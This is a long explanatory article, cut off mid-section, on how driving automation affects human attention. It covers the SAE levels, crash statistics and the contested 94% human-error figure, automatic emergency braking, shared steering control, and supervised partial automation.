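# Self-driving cars and human attention: why automation relieves it, and what is traded away

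## What driving asks of a person's attention, and how automation divides the task

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. Some hold their lane and their distance on a motorway while the owner watches the road, and others carry paying passengers across a city with nobody in the driver's seat. For the person inside, the main difference is how much attention they must still give, and when. Ordinary driving requires almost continuous attention, and people often fail to give it. This is one reason engineers want to automate driving, though they disagree about how much of the task to leave to a person.

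### The layers of the task

Researchers commonly divide driving into three layers of work, which the psychologist John Michon set out in 1985. *Modeling Driver Behavior* (2006) summarises them as operational processes, which handle the controls and keep the car stable, tactical processes, which govern safe interaction with other vehicles and the surroundings, and strategic processes, which cover higher-level planning. Choosing a route is strategic, choosing to overtake or give way is tactical, and controlling steering and speed is operational. A driver might think about the route twice in an hour and about overtaking every few minutes, but makes small steering corrections every second or so, almost without thinking.

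ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) divides real-time driving into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what turns up, planning manoeuvres, and making the car conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. It classes monitoring as both operational and tactical, which seems right, since a cyclist ahead may call for light braking or a different plan. Together, the subtasks make up the "dynamic driving task", which excludes strategic decisions such as where to go, so a car that performs the whole task still needs someone to give it a destination.

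Drivers can steer without watching the road continuously. *Supervisory Behaviour In Automobile Driving* measures the time available to them as time-to-line-crossing, the time left before the car reaches either edge of its lane if the steering stays as it is. A car with 90 centimetres of room on one side, drifting that way at 30 centimetres a second, has three seconds. The experimenters tested the idea by briefly blocking drivers' view of the road at different speeds. A person who steers by hand can therefore look away briefly, but has to look back every few seconds to stay in the lane. Software that centres the car in its lane removes this regular prompt to look at the road, but the driver still needs to spot a stationary lorry.

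### Workload, vigilance and situation awareness

Three terms from psychology describe what can go wrong here, and people often run them together.

- Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up at a given moment.
- Vigilance is keeping attention on something that rarely changes, in order to notice a rare event.
- Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

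A driver is travelling at 110 kilometres an hour on a dry, half-empty motorway, and her car has been holding its lane and speed for forty minutes. Her workload is very low. She last checked a mirror some minutes ago, so she does not know that a motorcyclist is riding just behind her left shoulder, and she has not noticed the hazard lights on a lorry far ahead. Her situation awareness is poor, and the low workload does not improve it, because nothing in her task forces her to check her surroundings. If the lorry stops, her workload will jump to more than she can manage, because she must look, understand, decide and steer while the car covers about 30 metres every second.

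Vigilance would have helped keep her knowledge up to date, but would not have guaranteed it. She could keep her eyes on the road, see the hazard lights, and fail to realise that they mark the end of a queue. A camera tracking her gaze would not detect the mistake. By contrast, the same driver joining the motorway in heavy rain has a high workload and may know exactly where every nearby car is. So a designer who sets out to "reduce the burden on the driver" has not specified which of these quantities will change, or in which direction.

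### The SAE levels

The usual vocabulary for dividing the task between person and machine comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards. Its standard J3016, first issued in 2014, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The newest edition appears to be *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which the standards reseller Nimonik lists as the current revision, dated September 2026. Its summary describes Level 5 as automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive". The definitions that follow come from the April 2021 edition, which research published in 2026 still cites and which is technically equivalent to the joint ISO/SAE document. A new version of that joint document is at the committee-draft stage, according to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation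 systems*, an entry in the German standards body's list of projects.

A system's operational design domain is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as dense motorway traffic or the centre of one city. The fallback is the person or system that must bring the car to safety when the automation can no longer drive, either because something has broken or because the car is leaving that domain. The levels differ in whether the person or the system steers and controls the speed, watches the road, and acts as the fallback.

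| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches? | Who is the fallback? | What may the person do with their eyes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Watch the road |
| 1: driver assistance | Person does one, system the other | Person | Person | Watch the road |
| 2: partial automation | System | Person | Person | Watch the road |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the car signals | Look away, but stay ready to respond |
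| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Look away or sleep |
| 5: full automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System | Look away or sleep |

The answers hold only while the system is switched on and, below Level 5, inside its operational design domain. They describe the role engineers designed the system for, and a country's traffic law may allow the person less freedom.

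The last column does not change until Level 3. Level 2 relieves the driver's hands and feet but not the duty to watch, because, according to ISO/SAE International, a Level 2 system has only "limited" detection of objects and events, the part associated with steering and speed control. Such a system may follow lane markings and the car in front very well and still have no adequate response to debris on the road or a person stepping out from behind a van. Drivers will find it hard to tell this system from one that detects everything, since the two behave alike on most journeys.

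The Level 2 driver must also decide unprompted when to step in, often with no warning except what they see. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 occasions on real roads when control passed from a Level 2 system back to the driver during ordinary lane keeping or car following. When the driver braked or steered, that action began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. This is consistent with the driver's role, but pressing the brake is often what switches the system off, and the sample leaves out occasions when a driver should have acted and did not.

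At Level 3, the system does all of the watching inside its domain, and the person becomes what the standard calls a fallback-ready user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, describes this as someone qualified and able to drive who is "receptive" to the car's requests and to evident failures of the vehicle. Someone in that role can read a magazine but cannot sleep. When the system reaches its limit, it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving, and ISO/SAE International expect it to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. If the person does not respond, the vehicle may take a last-resort measure such as stopping in its lane. Some Level 3 systems can instead pull onto a clear shoulder when there is one, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere in their domain.

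That guarantee defines Level 4. The system must itself reach a minimal risk condition, the safest stopped state available when the car cannot continue. ISO/SAE International give the example of a car confined to a city centre that suffers a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help, all without any action from a passenger. A Level 4 feature may still let the person ignore only a small part of a journey. For example, a system that only parks the car in one particular garage can be Level 4, even if the owner drives all the way there by hand. The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels on one trip.

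All but the last level have been on the road for some time. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Honda sold the first car with a Level 3 system in 2021 and that Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened the first Level 4 taxi service in 2020, but that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026. The guide also repeats a popular shorthand, "hands off" for Level 2, "eyes off" for Level 3 and "mind off" for Level 4. This is a little misleading, because many Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel, and a Level 3 user whose mind is entirely off may be of little use when asked to take over.

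### Where the levels confuse people

The engineers who wrote the 2021 edition wanted a sharp boundary between Levels 2 and 3. One of them told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that they wanted "a very bright line" there and that terms such as "Level 2-Plus" describe nothing: "There are no in-betweens!" This is correct about roles, because the person either must watch or need not. If a driver stops watching at Level 2, the car is still at Level 2 and the driver is neglecting a duty they still hold in full.

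Buyers are less clear about this line. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of criticisms of J3016, cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when not even a Level 3 car was on sale in Europe. The researchers expect the confusion to grow as regulators admit Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and that start lane changes by themselves. Specialists can be confused too. The same paper places lane keeping assistance at Level 1, whereas ISO/SAE International exclude it from driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment (the paper seems to mean the kind that steers continuously). They exclude automatic emergency braking for the same reason, so a car that can brake hard for a pedestrian by itself may still count as Level 0.

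Kim and colleagues also point out that SAE's numbers name categories and do not rank them, although most people read them as a ranking. This misreading confuses the question of attention because it implies that each higher level makes the person's job a bit easier and the car a bit safer, and neither follows from the definitions.

### What the person loses along with the work

Automating any part of driving also takes away some of the knowledge and readiness that make a person useful as a backup. A driver who steers and brakes learns without trying how slippery the road is and how close the traffic is, while one who only supervises has to keep track of these things deliberately. When the system allows people to look away, they lose much of this knowledge and have to rebuild it in the seconds after a takeover request, which can take longer than putting a hand back on the wheel.

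However, relieving the driver of steering also frees mental capacity, which the driver could use to look further ahead and check the mirrors more often. Experiments are needed to show whether people do use it for the road, or for their phones and their own thoughts, and the case for partial automation depends heavily on the answer. At Level 4, the loss of attention no longer matters inside the operational design domain, because nobody relies on the person there. ISO/SAE International even allow designers of Level 4 and 5 systems to prevent passengers from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash.

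That last provision shows why the machine's autonomy and the passenger's own control need separate names. Autonomy is how much of the driving the system does without human help. Control is how far the person can decide what happens to them, such as by choosing where the car goes, stopping it or overruling it. One can increase while the other decreases. A Level 2 driver can take over at any moment, since the system must disengage immediately on request, while a passenger in a driverless taxi may have no steering wheel. Yet the taxi may give a blind person far more control over daily life than any car with a steering wheel does. ISO/SAE International advise against the terms "autonomous", "self-driving" and even "control".

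Designers have proposed four ways of dividing the work:

- The driver keeps driving, and the machine stays in the background as a backstop that warns or brakes when a crash is close.
- The machine steers and controls the speed while a person supervises it and watches the road throughout.
- The machine drives and the person may look away, on condition that they take over when the car signals.
- The machine drives within set limits and brings itself to a safe stop when it must, so that nobody in the car needs to be ready for anything.

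## Why designers want to relieve the driver's attention

Designers have at least five reasons for relieving the driver's attention. They want to reduce crashes, make driving less tiring and stressful, free the driver's time for other things, let people who cannot drive travel by car, and run taxis and trucks without a paid driver. Safety has the most data behind it, although its best-known statistic supports much less than people claim.

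### Distraction and drowsiness

In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's research note *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) links 3,208 of those deaths, or 8%, to crashes with a distracted driver. Almost half of the 3,208 were outside the distracted driver's vehicle. A companion note, *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), reports 644 deaths involving drowsy drivers, or 1.6% of all road deaths.

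Both numbers are probably too low, because they depend on what police write down after a crash. Some crash forms have a field for distraction, while others leave it to the officer's written account. NHTSA warns of under-reporting in some states and over-reporting in others. Drivers who were reading a message also have a reason not to mention it. An earlier NHTSA cost study, based on observation of everyday driving, estimated that distraction was involved in 29% of all crashes and in 10,546 deaths in 2019. That is also about 29% of that year's deaths, so the study seems to assume that distraction is as common in fatal crashes as in minor ones, when it could be more or less common.

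In the roadside counts of NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024*, the share of drivers holding a phone to their ear fell from 3.8% in 2015 to 1.9% in 2024, while the share visibly handling a device rose from 2.2% to 4.5%. This change is probably for the worse, since typing usually requires looking at the screen.

Drowsiness leaves an officer even less evidence. No test measures it the way a test measures alcohol, and the impact wakes a driver who had dozed off. *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group financed by US insurers, points out that when a driver dies alone in a single-vehicle crash, the officer can only make an educated guess about whether the driver was drowsy.

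The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) estimates how many fatal crashes involve a drowsy driver. Even in a sample of crashes that NHTSA investigators examined in depth, they could not determine the state of attention of 41% of the drivers, or of 83% of the drivers who died. The foundation fitted a statistical model to this sample, using facts such as the driver's age, the hour, the speed limit and the type of collision, and applied it to every fatal crash that involved a passenger vehicle. It estimated that 17.6% of these crashes involved a drowsy driver (95% confidence interval 11.9% to 23.4%), and that crashes involving a drowsy driver killed 29,834 people over the five years.

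To test the model, the foundation took drivers whose state was known, hid that state for 40% of them and used the model to estimate it. Over 100 repetitions, the estimated share of drowsy drivers differed from the true share by an average of 0.7 percentage points. This suggests that the model works for the kind of driver investigators could assess, but it doesn't show whether the model is right about drivers who died, whose state is mostly unknown. Still, even the lower end of the interval is about seven times the official share.

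*Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (Macek, 2026), a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, applies these results to 2023 and estimates 6,326 deaths, ten times the official count it cites for comparison. General Motors, which sells a system that detects drowsy drivers, supported the report. Macek also cites video from volunteers' cars, in which researchers judged the driver drowsy before about 9% of 701 crashes, compared with 1.57% of ordinary driving. An alert driver would not necessarily have avoided all of these crashes. About a third of the drowsy drivers in the foundation's fatal crashes had also been drinking.

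### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Supporters of automation often say that human error causes about 94% of crashes. The number comes from a 2005–2007 NHTSA survey in which researchers went to crash scenes, interviewed the people involved and examined the vehicles and the road. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarises the results for 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million.

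The researchers normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent and often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and left it unknown in the rest. NHTSA warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault.

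A case in NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) shows why the warning matters. A woman was trying to pass a minivan on a curving highway in the rain. Her pickup's rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left (less than a millimetre), and she felt the back of the truck slip before she lost control. The researchers listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but coded the critical reason as a driver's decision error, driving too fast for the conditions. They could just as reasonably have blamed the tyres or the rain. One Maine resident nevertheless sent the 2015 fact sheet to the state's legislature to argue against vehicle safety inspections, claiming that drivers cause 94% of accidents.

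The survey also had limitations. The researchers inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily miss mechanical faults. They also sampled crashes only between 6 a.m. and midnight, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that fatal drowsy-driving crashes were most numerous between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m.

Only some of the driver errors concern attention. Of the crashes assigned to drivers, 41% involved recognition errors, such as distraction or failing to look properly, and 7% involved sleep and similar failures. Another 33% involved decisions, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap, and 11% involved poor execution, such as oversteering. Recognition errors and sleep together account for about 45% of all the crashes in the survey, which is less than half the number people quote but still a strong reason to help drivers notice things.

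A more basic objection is that removing the driver replaces the driver's errors with the machine's. Suppose that a driver's error is the last event leading to 94 of every 100 crashes, and that software would avoid half of those crashes but cause ten that a person would have avoided. Then 63 crashes would remain, a reduction of 37%. These inputs are invented, but any estimate of the benefit needs such numbers, and the survey lacks them because it covers only crashes. It omits the far more numerous occasions when a driver noticed a danger and dealt with it, as the machine would also have to do.

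### What automation could prevent

IIHS made a more cautious estimate in 2020, using more than 5,000 crashes from the same period. Its researchers imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself. According to AASHTO Journal's *Study*, they assumed that such vehicles would prevent crashes caused exclusively by perception errors and those involving an incapacitated driver. The first group made up 23% of crashes and the second 10%, so automation would prevent about a third (IIHS, 2020). The rest mostly involved more complex errors, which CarSifu's *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* lists as wrong assumptions about other road users, unsuitable speeds and badly chosen evasive manoeuvres.

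Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry group, objected that IIHS was wrong to assume that automated cars could prevent only those two kinds of crash, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds*. The objection seems right, since software that always keeps to the speed limit should avoid some crashes that speeding drivers do not. However, the estimate of a third in IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) applies if automated systems "drive too much like people", a condition that the headlines dropped.

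So the estimate describes a car that sees better than a person but chooses its speed and gaps as a person would. A more careful car might do better, but a real one might do worse, because IIHS assumed perfect perception and no new faults. Both the 94% figure and the one-third estimate are based on crashes from about twenty years ago. Crash records from automated cars already in service offer a more direct test.

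### Comfort, time, access and wages

The other four reasons would matter even if automation left the number of crashes unchanged.

Fatigue makes driving less safe and more unpleasant, and many people cannot avoid it. Macek cites a survey of 2,205 nurses in which 30% said they had dozed off while commuting, and another in which 24% of long-haul truck drivers said they often kept driving despite fatigue, bad weather or heavy traffic. Breaks and caffeine help, but only for a while. Designers hope that a car that steers itself will leave people less tired at the end of a trip.

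The case for relieving stress is less certain. Most drivers would probably be glad to hand over the tedious work of creeping through a traffic jam, but a person supervising software they do not quite trust may be tenser than one who is driving. Lane-centring software can also take over some of the driving without relieving stress that comes from outside the car. One driver in NHTSA's crash survey had spent 14 of the previous 24 hours in airports and on planes, and had just collected her runaway brother from the police, when her car left a wet road.

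Freed time is worth money, and governments already estimate its value when they decide whether to build a road. In 2016, US Department of Transportation guidance valued an hour of local personal travel at half the median hourly household income, or $13.60 in 2015 dollars. This figure represents what people would pay to avoid an hour of travel altogether. A commuter who reads in a self-driving car still has to make the trip, so the gain is only what they would pay to ride for an hour instead of driving.

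Access matters most to people who cannot drive, such as those who are blind, have uncontrolled epilepsy or are too young for a licence. A car that needs a human ready to take over is useless to them unless someone who can drive comes along. Even a driverless taxi solves only part of the problem, because a human taxi driver may also fold a wheelchair, carry a bag or walk a passenger to the door.

Automation appeals to taxi and truck operators because they pay a driver for every hour, including the hours a taxi spends waiting for a fare. Truck drivers must also rest, and US rules generally limit them to 11 hours of driving between long breaks, while a driverless truck could stop only for fuel, loading and repairs. Some of the labour moves to people who clean the vehicles and assist them remotely. If one remote worker on a driver's wage could look after ten taxis, that part of the wage bill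 would fall by 90%. If the worker could look after only two, it would fall by half. Operators would benefit from these savings, but some drivers would lose their whole income.

### How the reasons pull apart

Any of these systems might help a nurse driving home after a night shift. If she drives herself, a lane-departure warning may wake her when she drifts. Partial automation (Level 2) gives her less to do, but she must still watch the road, which is especially hard for someone who is falling asleep. Conditional automation (Level 3) lets her look at her phone but not sleep. Only driverless operation (Level 4) lets her close her eyes, which is what she wants. For her safety alone, a good alarm and a taxi home might be better than Level 2 or Level 3.

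The same split can be shown in money for a commuter who drives 30 minutes each way on 230 days a year. That is 230 hours, two-thirds of them on a motorway. At $13.60 an hour, the burden is $3,128 a year. If being free to read or work made time in the car a third less burdensome, a figure assumed only for illustration, it would be worth about $4.53 an hour.

| System | Hours a year when the commuter may look away | Value of the freed time |
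|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 to 2 | 0 | $0 |
| Level 3, motorway only | 153 | about $700 |
| Level 4, motorway only | 153, with sleep allowed | about $700, or more if the commuter values sleep above reading |
| Level 4 or 5, door to door | 230 | about $1,040 |

A different assumption would change the other amounts, but the figure for Level 2 would stay at zero because Level 2 frees no time for anything else. It may still be worth buying for comfort. Where a system works can matter as much as its level. If the Level 3 system worked only in traffic jams, and the commuter spent ten minutes a day in them, the benefit would drop to about $170 a year. Larger savings might also lead people to live further from work and drive more, which would offset some of the gain for everyone else.

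A Level 2 driver can gain most of that $700 by reading anyway, as long as nothing goes wrong. Google gave up on supervised driving after a 2012 test in which employees commuting in the cars stopped paying attention. A designer who cares mainly about safety therefore has reason to keep the driver busy and alert, and to use the machine's faster reactions only when the driver misses something. A designer who wants to sell free time needs at least Level 3, and one serving passengers who cannot drive, or taxi firms that want to save on wages, needs Level 4.

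## Keep the driver driving and let the machine step in

Under the first approach, a person steers, brakes and watches the road for the whole journey, and the machine acts only when a crash is close. Steering and braking help drivers maintain situation awareness, but they still have lapses. Software often interprets a street scene worse than a person does, but it checks the road ahead many times a second, and does this as well in the fifth hour as in the first. Supporters therefore want the machine to back up the person, and consider the reverse a mistake.

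### Why it matters who backs up whom

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who is driving misses one serious hazard in 100 and an emergency-braking system misses one in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard once in 1,000. Now suppose the machine drives and the person watches. If long spells of watching make the person miss one hazard in five, both will miss the same hazard once in 50, or 20 times as often, with the same person and the same software. A machine good enough to drive would presumably miss fewer than one in ten, but it would have to miss no more than one in 200 to match the first arrangement.

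The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the underlying argument about process plants and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She doubted that people could effectively monitor a machine that rarely fails. She also pointed out that operators who aren't controlling a process lack detailed knowledge of its current state, and that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. So she looked at ways for a computer to assist a person who stays in control, such as giving advice, catching errors and helping when the workload is high.

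Her advice on catching errors applies well to cars. In most cases she preferred checking the effects of an action to checking each step, because checking effects requires no assumptions about how the person means to reach the goal. An automatic emergency brake responds to an effect, the shrinking gap, whether the driver is texting or has misjudged the speed of the car in front. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary.

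Bainbridge's evidence on workload was more mixed. In one pair of experiments, people did a single simple task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She concluded that help is most useful when the workload is high. Lane-centring software mostly helps when the workload is low, since it works best on an easy motorway and leaves the driver to handle the difficult parts.

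### How automatic emergency braking works

NHTSA's definition, which the truck-equipment association NTEA reproduces, covers a system that detects an imminent crash and then either brakes, if the driver has not done so, or adds force to the driver's own braking. A typical system goes through these steps many times a second:

1. Cameras, radar or both measure the distance to objects ahead and how quickly each gap is closing.
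2. Software estimates which objects lie in the car's path.
3. For each of those, it calculates the time to collision.
4. If that time falls below a threshold, the car warns the driver.
5. If the driver does not respond and the time keeps falling, the car brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, the car brakes harder.

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, assuming that neither vehicle changes its speed or path. If a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) is 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20 metres a second, the closing speed is 10 metres a second and the time to collision is 4 seconds. An attentive driver has time to brake gently. A driver who looks at her phone for the next two seconds will look up to a gap of 20 metres and a time to collision of 2 seconds.

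How long the system can wait depends on the closing speed. On a dry road, hard braking might slow a car by about 8 metres a second every second. The gap it needs is the square of the closing speed divided by twice that deceleration. At a closing speed of 10 metres a second, that is 100 ÷ 16, or about 6 metres, so the car can avoid the lorry by braking as late as 0.6 seconds before it would hit. If the lorry is standing still, the closing speed is 30 metres a second, and the car needs 56 metres and must start braking 1.9 seconds before impact. If it started braking with only 40 metres left, it would still hit the lorry at about 58 kilometres an hour.

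A driver can also avoid a lorry by steering. A hard swerve takes roughly 0.9 seconds to move the car two metres sideways, at almost any speed. With the slower lorry, the system can wait until it is too late to swerve and still brake in time. With the stationary lorry, it must brake about a second before that point, when an attentive driver may be about to steer round it. So at high closing speeds the designer has to choose between braking too late to prevent some crashes and braking when some drivers neither need nor want it.

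Time to collision can also understate danger. If a car follows five metres behind another at exactly the same speed, the closing speed is zero, so this measure predicts no collision, even though there would be almost no time to react if the car in front braked. Designers therefore also need to account for the gap and the other car's braking.

### Toyota's Guardian

An emergency brake can only slow the car, but Toyota has proposed a system called Guardian that can also steer and accelerate. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), a trade-show speech, Pratt described its purpose as "amplifying, rather than replacing human ability". The driver controls the car unless Guardian predicts a crash. It then alerts the driver and combines its own inputs with the driver's to correct the car's course.

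Pratt compared this to a modern fighter jet, in which the pilot moves the stick and a computer translates the pilot's intent into movements that keep the aircraft stable. In the car, software continually estimates the range of safe movements, called the "safety envelope". The driver feels fully in control well inside the envelope, and the system begins to nudge the car back as it nears the edge, so control never switches from driver to system at a single moment.

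In one closed-course demonstration, a car pulled out from behind a row of parked vehicles, too suddenly for braking alone to help, and Guardian steered into the next lane and back. Toyota's engineers also recreated a three-car motorway crash that one of their test vehicles had recorded, and found that the best response was to accelerate out of the way. Both were the company's own demonstrations, and neither shows how often Guardian would intervene wrongly in ordinary traffic.

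Toyota was also developing a driverless system, Chauffeur, but Pratt put most of the effort into Guardian because he thought it could start saving lives sooner. He doubted that anyone was close to teaching a machine what a police officer means by waving a car to a stop at a green light, and with Guardian the person still handles such situations. That argument has weakened, partly because driverless taxis now carry passengers and partly because Guardian has been slow to arrive. Gardner Web's *Toyota Pushes Its Driver Assist System as Rival to Waymo* reported that Toyota did not expect Guardian before the early 2020s, and a later, undated trade report, EEDesignIt's *Driving Human-Machine Collaboration*, describes researchers as still working on it.

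### Sharing the steering wheel

Guardian's blending of inputs is a form of shared control, in which a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* contrasts this with traded control, in which they take turns. However, in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) found little agreement on the definition of shared control.

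Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the simplest formula for combining the two inputs:

steering command = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × system's input

Here λ (lambda) is the driver's share of the authority, from 0 (the machine drives alone) to 1 (the person drives alone). If λ is 0.75 and the driver steers 4 degrees left while the system steers straight ahead, the car steers 3 degrees left. The share can stay fixed or change from moment to moment. In the computer simulations of *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the automation gave way when the driver held the wheel firmly enough to steer well.

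The driver's experience depends on where the car combines human and automated steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both turn the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the system is steering and push against it. Some cars with electronic steering could instead combine the inputs after the driver has turned the wheel, so the car may turn less than the driver steered. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) note in *Haptic shared control* that design guidelines commonly call for continuous interaction and for the human to keep final authority. Haptic control seems better suited to both because drivers can feel a conflict with the system as it starts.

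Some cars on sale already have a modest version, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. A driver passing a wide lorry may want to move to the far side of the lane. If she turns the wheel slightly, lane-centring stays on in a cooperative car but switches off in others. Some engineers defend switching off because it avoids mode confusion, in which a driver thinks the system is off when it is on, or the other way round. Cooperative steering lets the driver share the steering, but it does not make her the main driver again, because both kinds of car are at Level 2.

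### What owners say they would do

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, tested for IIHS whether this difference matters. Between August 2023 and March 2024, they surveyed 1,260 owners online who used partial automation at least sometimes, with roughly a quarter driving each of four makes. The Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative, while lane-centring in the Tesla and General Motors cars stopped when the driver steered.

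Each owner watched three videos filmed from a car of the same make, with the system on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup and trailer whose wheels were on the lane line. In the third, the pickup weaved in and out of its lane before the car passed it. The researchers then asked whether the owners would steer to one side and how many hands they would have on the wheel. The table gives the share who answered "no hands". Its last column compares cooperative systems with the others, after adjusting for how often owners usually drove hands-free.

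| Video | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan | Owners of cooperative systems were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |
| Pickup on the line | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% | 40% less likely (95% interval 9% to 61%) |
| Weaving pickup | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% | 48% less likely (95% interval 22% to 67%) |

Few people in any group said they would keep their hands off the wheel, so the large percentages reflect small differences in the number of drivers. With the weaving pickup, the shares were about 10% and 5%, a difference of one driver in 20. Owners of cooperative systems were also 26% to 36% more likely, depending on the video, to say they would steer to one side.

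In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that small design differences "can nudge drivers toward safer habits". Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that people become reluctant to steer when they have to keep switching the system back on. This is plausible, but the survey measured what owners said they would do, and nobody observed them on the road. The owners had also chosen their own cars, so people who like to keep hold of the wheel may have bought different makes. Most owners in all four groups believed that their system stayed on when they steered, so if the design does affect them, it probably does so through habit.

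### The burden that remains, and the false alarms

The obvious objection to a backstop is that the driver still does all the work, so a commuter can't read and a tired nurse can't sleep. Pratt answered that Guardian would make driving more fun, which may be true on a winding road but doesn't help much in a traffic jam. In IIHS's survey, 66% to 76% of each group of owners preferred to let the system handle things on its own, while only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved in the steering.

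The driver's lapses remain too, and supporters reply that a lapse does no harm unless it coincides with a hazard that the machine also misses. That reply relies on the multiplication from earlier, which assumes that the two fail independently, and they probably don't. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, emergency braking had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Drivers also struggle in those conditions, so emergency braking is weakest in some of the situations where they most need it.

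False alarms are hard to avoid because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose a driver covers 15,000 kilometres a year and needs emergency braking once in ten years. A system that brakes for no reason once every 10,000 kilometres would be wrong 15 times for each time it was right. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, describes drivers' complaints that shadows from an overpass, or guardrails on a curve, had set off the brakes. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead, which in some cases stopped the truck completely in its lane.

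Supporters can fairly reply that an attentive driver will recognise a false warning and carry on, and that software that steers all the time also makes mistakes, with a less prepared person behind the wheel. This argument is weaker when the car brakes suddenly by mistake, because the driver behind may not be paying attention.

### The rules on emergency braking

US regulators have accepted the basic idea but are still arguing over how well the brakes must work. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles an hour for vehicles and 45 for pedestrians, whom they must detect in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.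 That is under 1% of US road deaths, perhaps partly because most new cars already have a less capable system. The carmakers' trade group said the standard would "frustrate drivers" and asked a court in January 2025 to review it, but the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. It said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, and asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because 90% of new cars have some form of emergency braking. The group found it especially puzzling that the same department was hurrying to approve driverless cars, which also rely on automatic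 braking. Jacob's *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (2026) points out that the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency completes the rulemaking. NHTSA's headline and the group's statement nevertheless both treat the extension as settled.

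## Let the machine drive while a person watches

Partial automation (Level 2) reverses the roles, so the car drives and the person is the backstop. Tesla's version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), had about 1.7 million paying customers by December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and Tesla's terms make the driver responsible throughout.

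### The makers' case

Carmakers argue that supervising is less tiring than driving, that two observers miss less than one, and that data from every trip can improve the software. General Motors and Ford rely mainly on the first argument, selling Super Cruise and BlueCruise as ways to make long motorway trips and traffic jams easier. Tesla uses all three arguments and makes further promises. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company, lists posts in which Tesla claimed that its system "gives you back time & energy" and that a computer "can never get sleepy".

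Automation plausibly reduces fatigue, since steering for hours is tiring. David Harkey of IIHS accepts that some drivers may find it makes long trips easier. The claim that it frees up the driver's time is harder to defend, since the driver still has to watch the road.

The car's cameras cover every side at once, which no driver can do. But the argument about two observers holds only while the person is paying attention.

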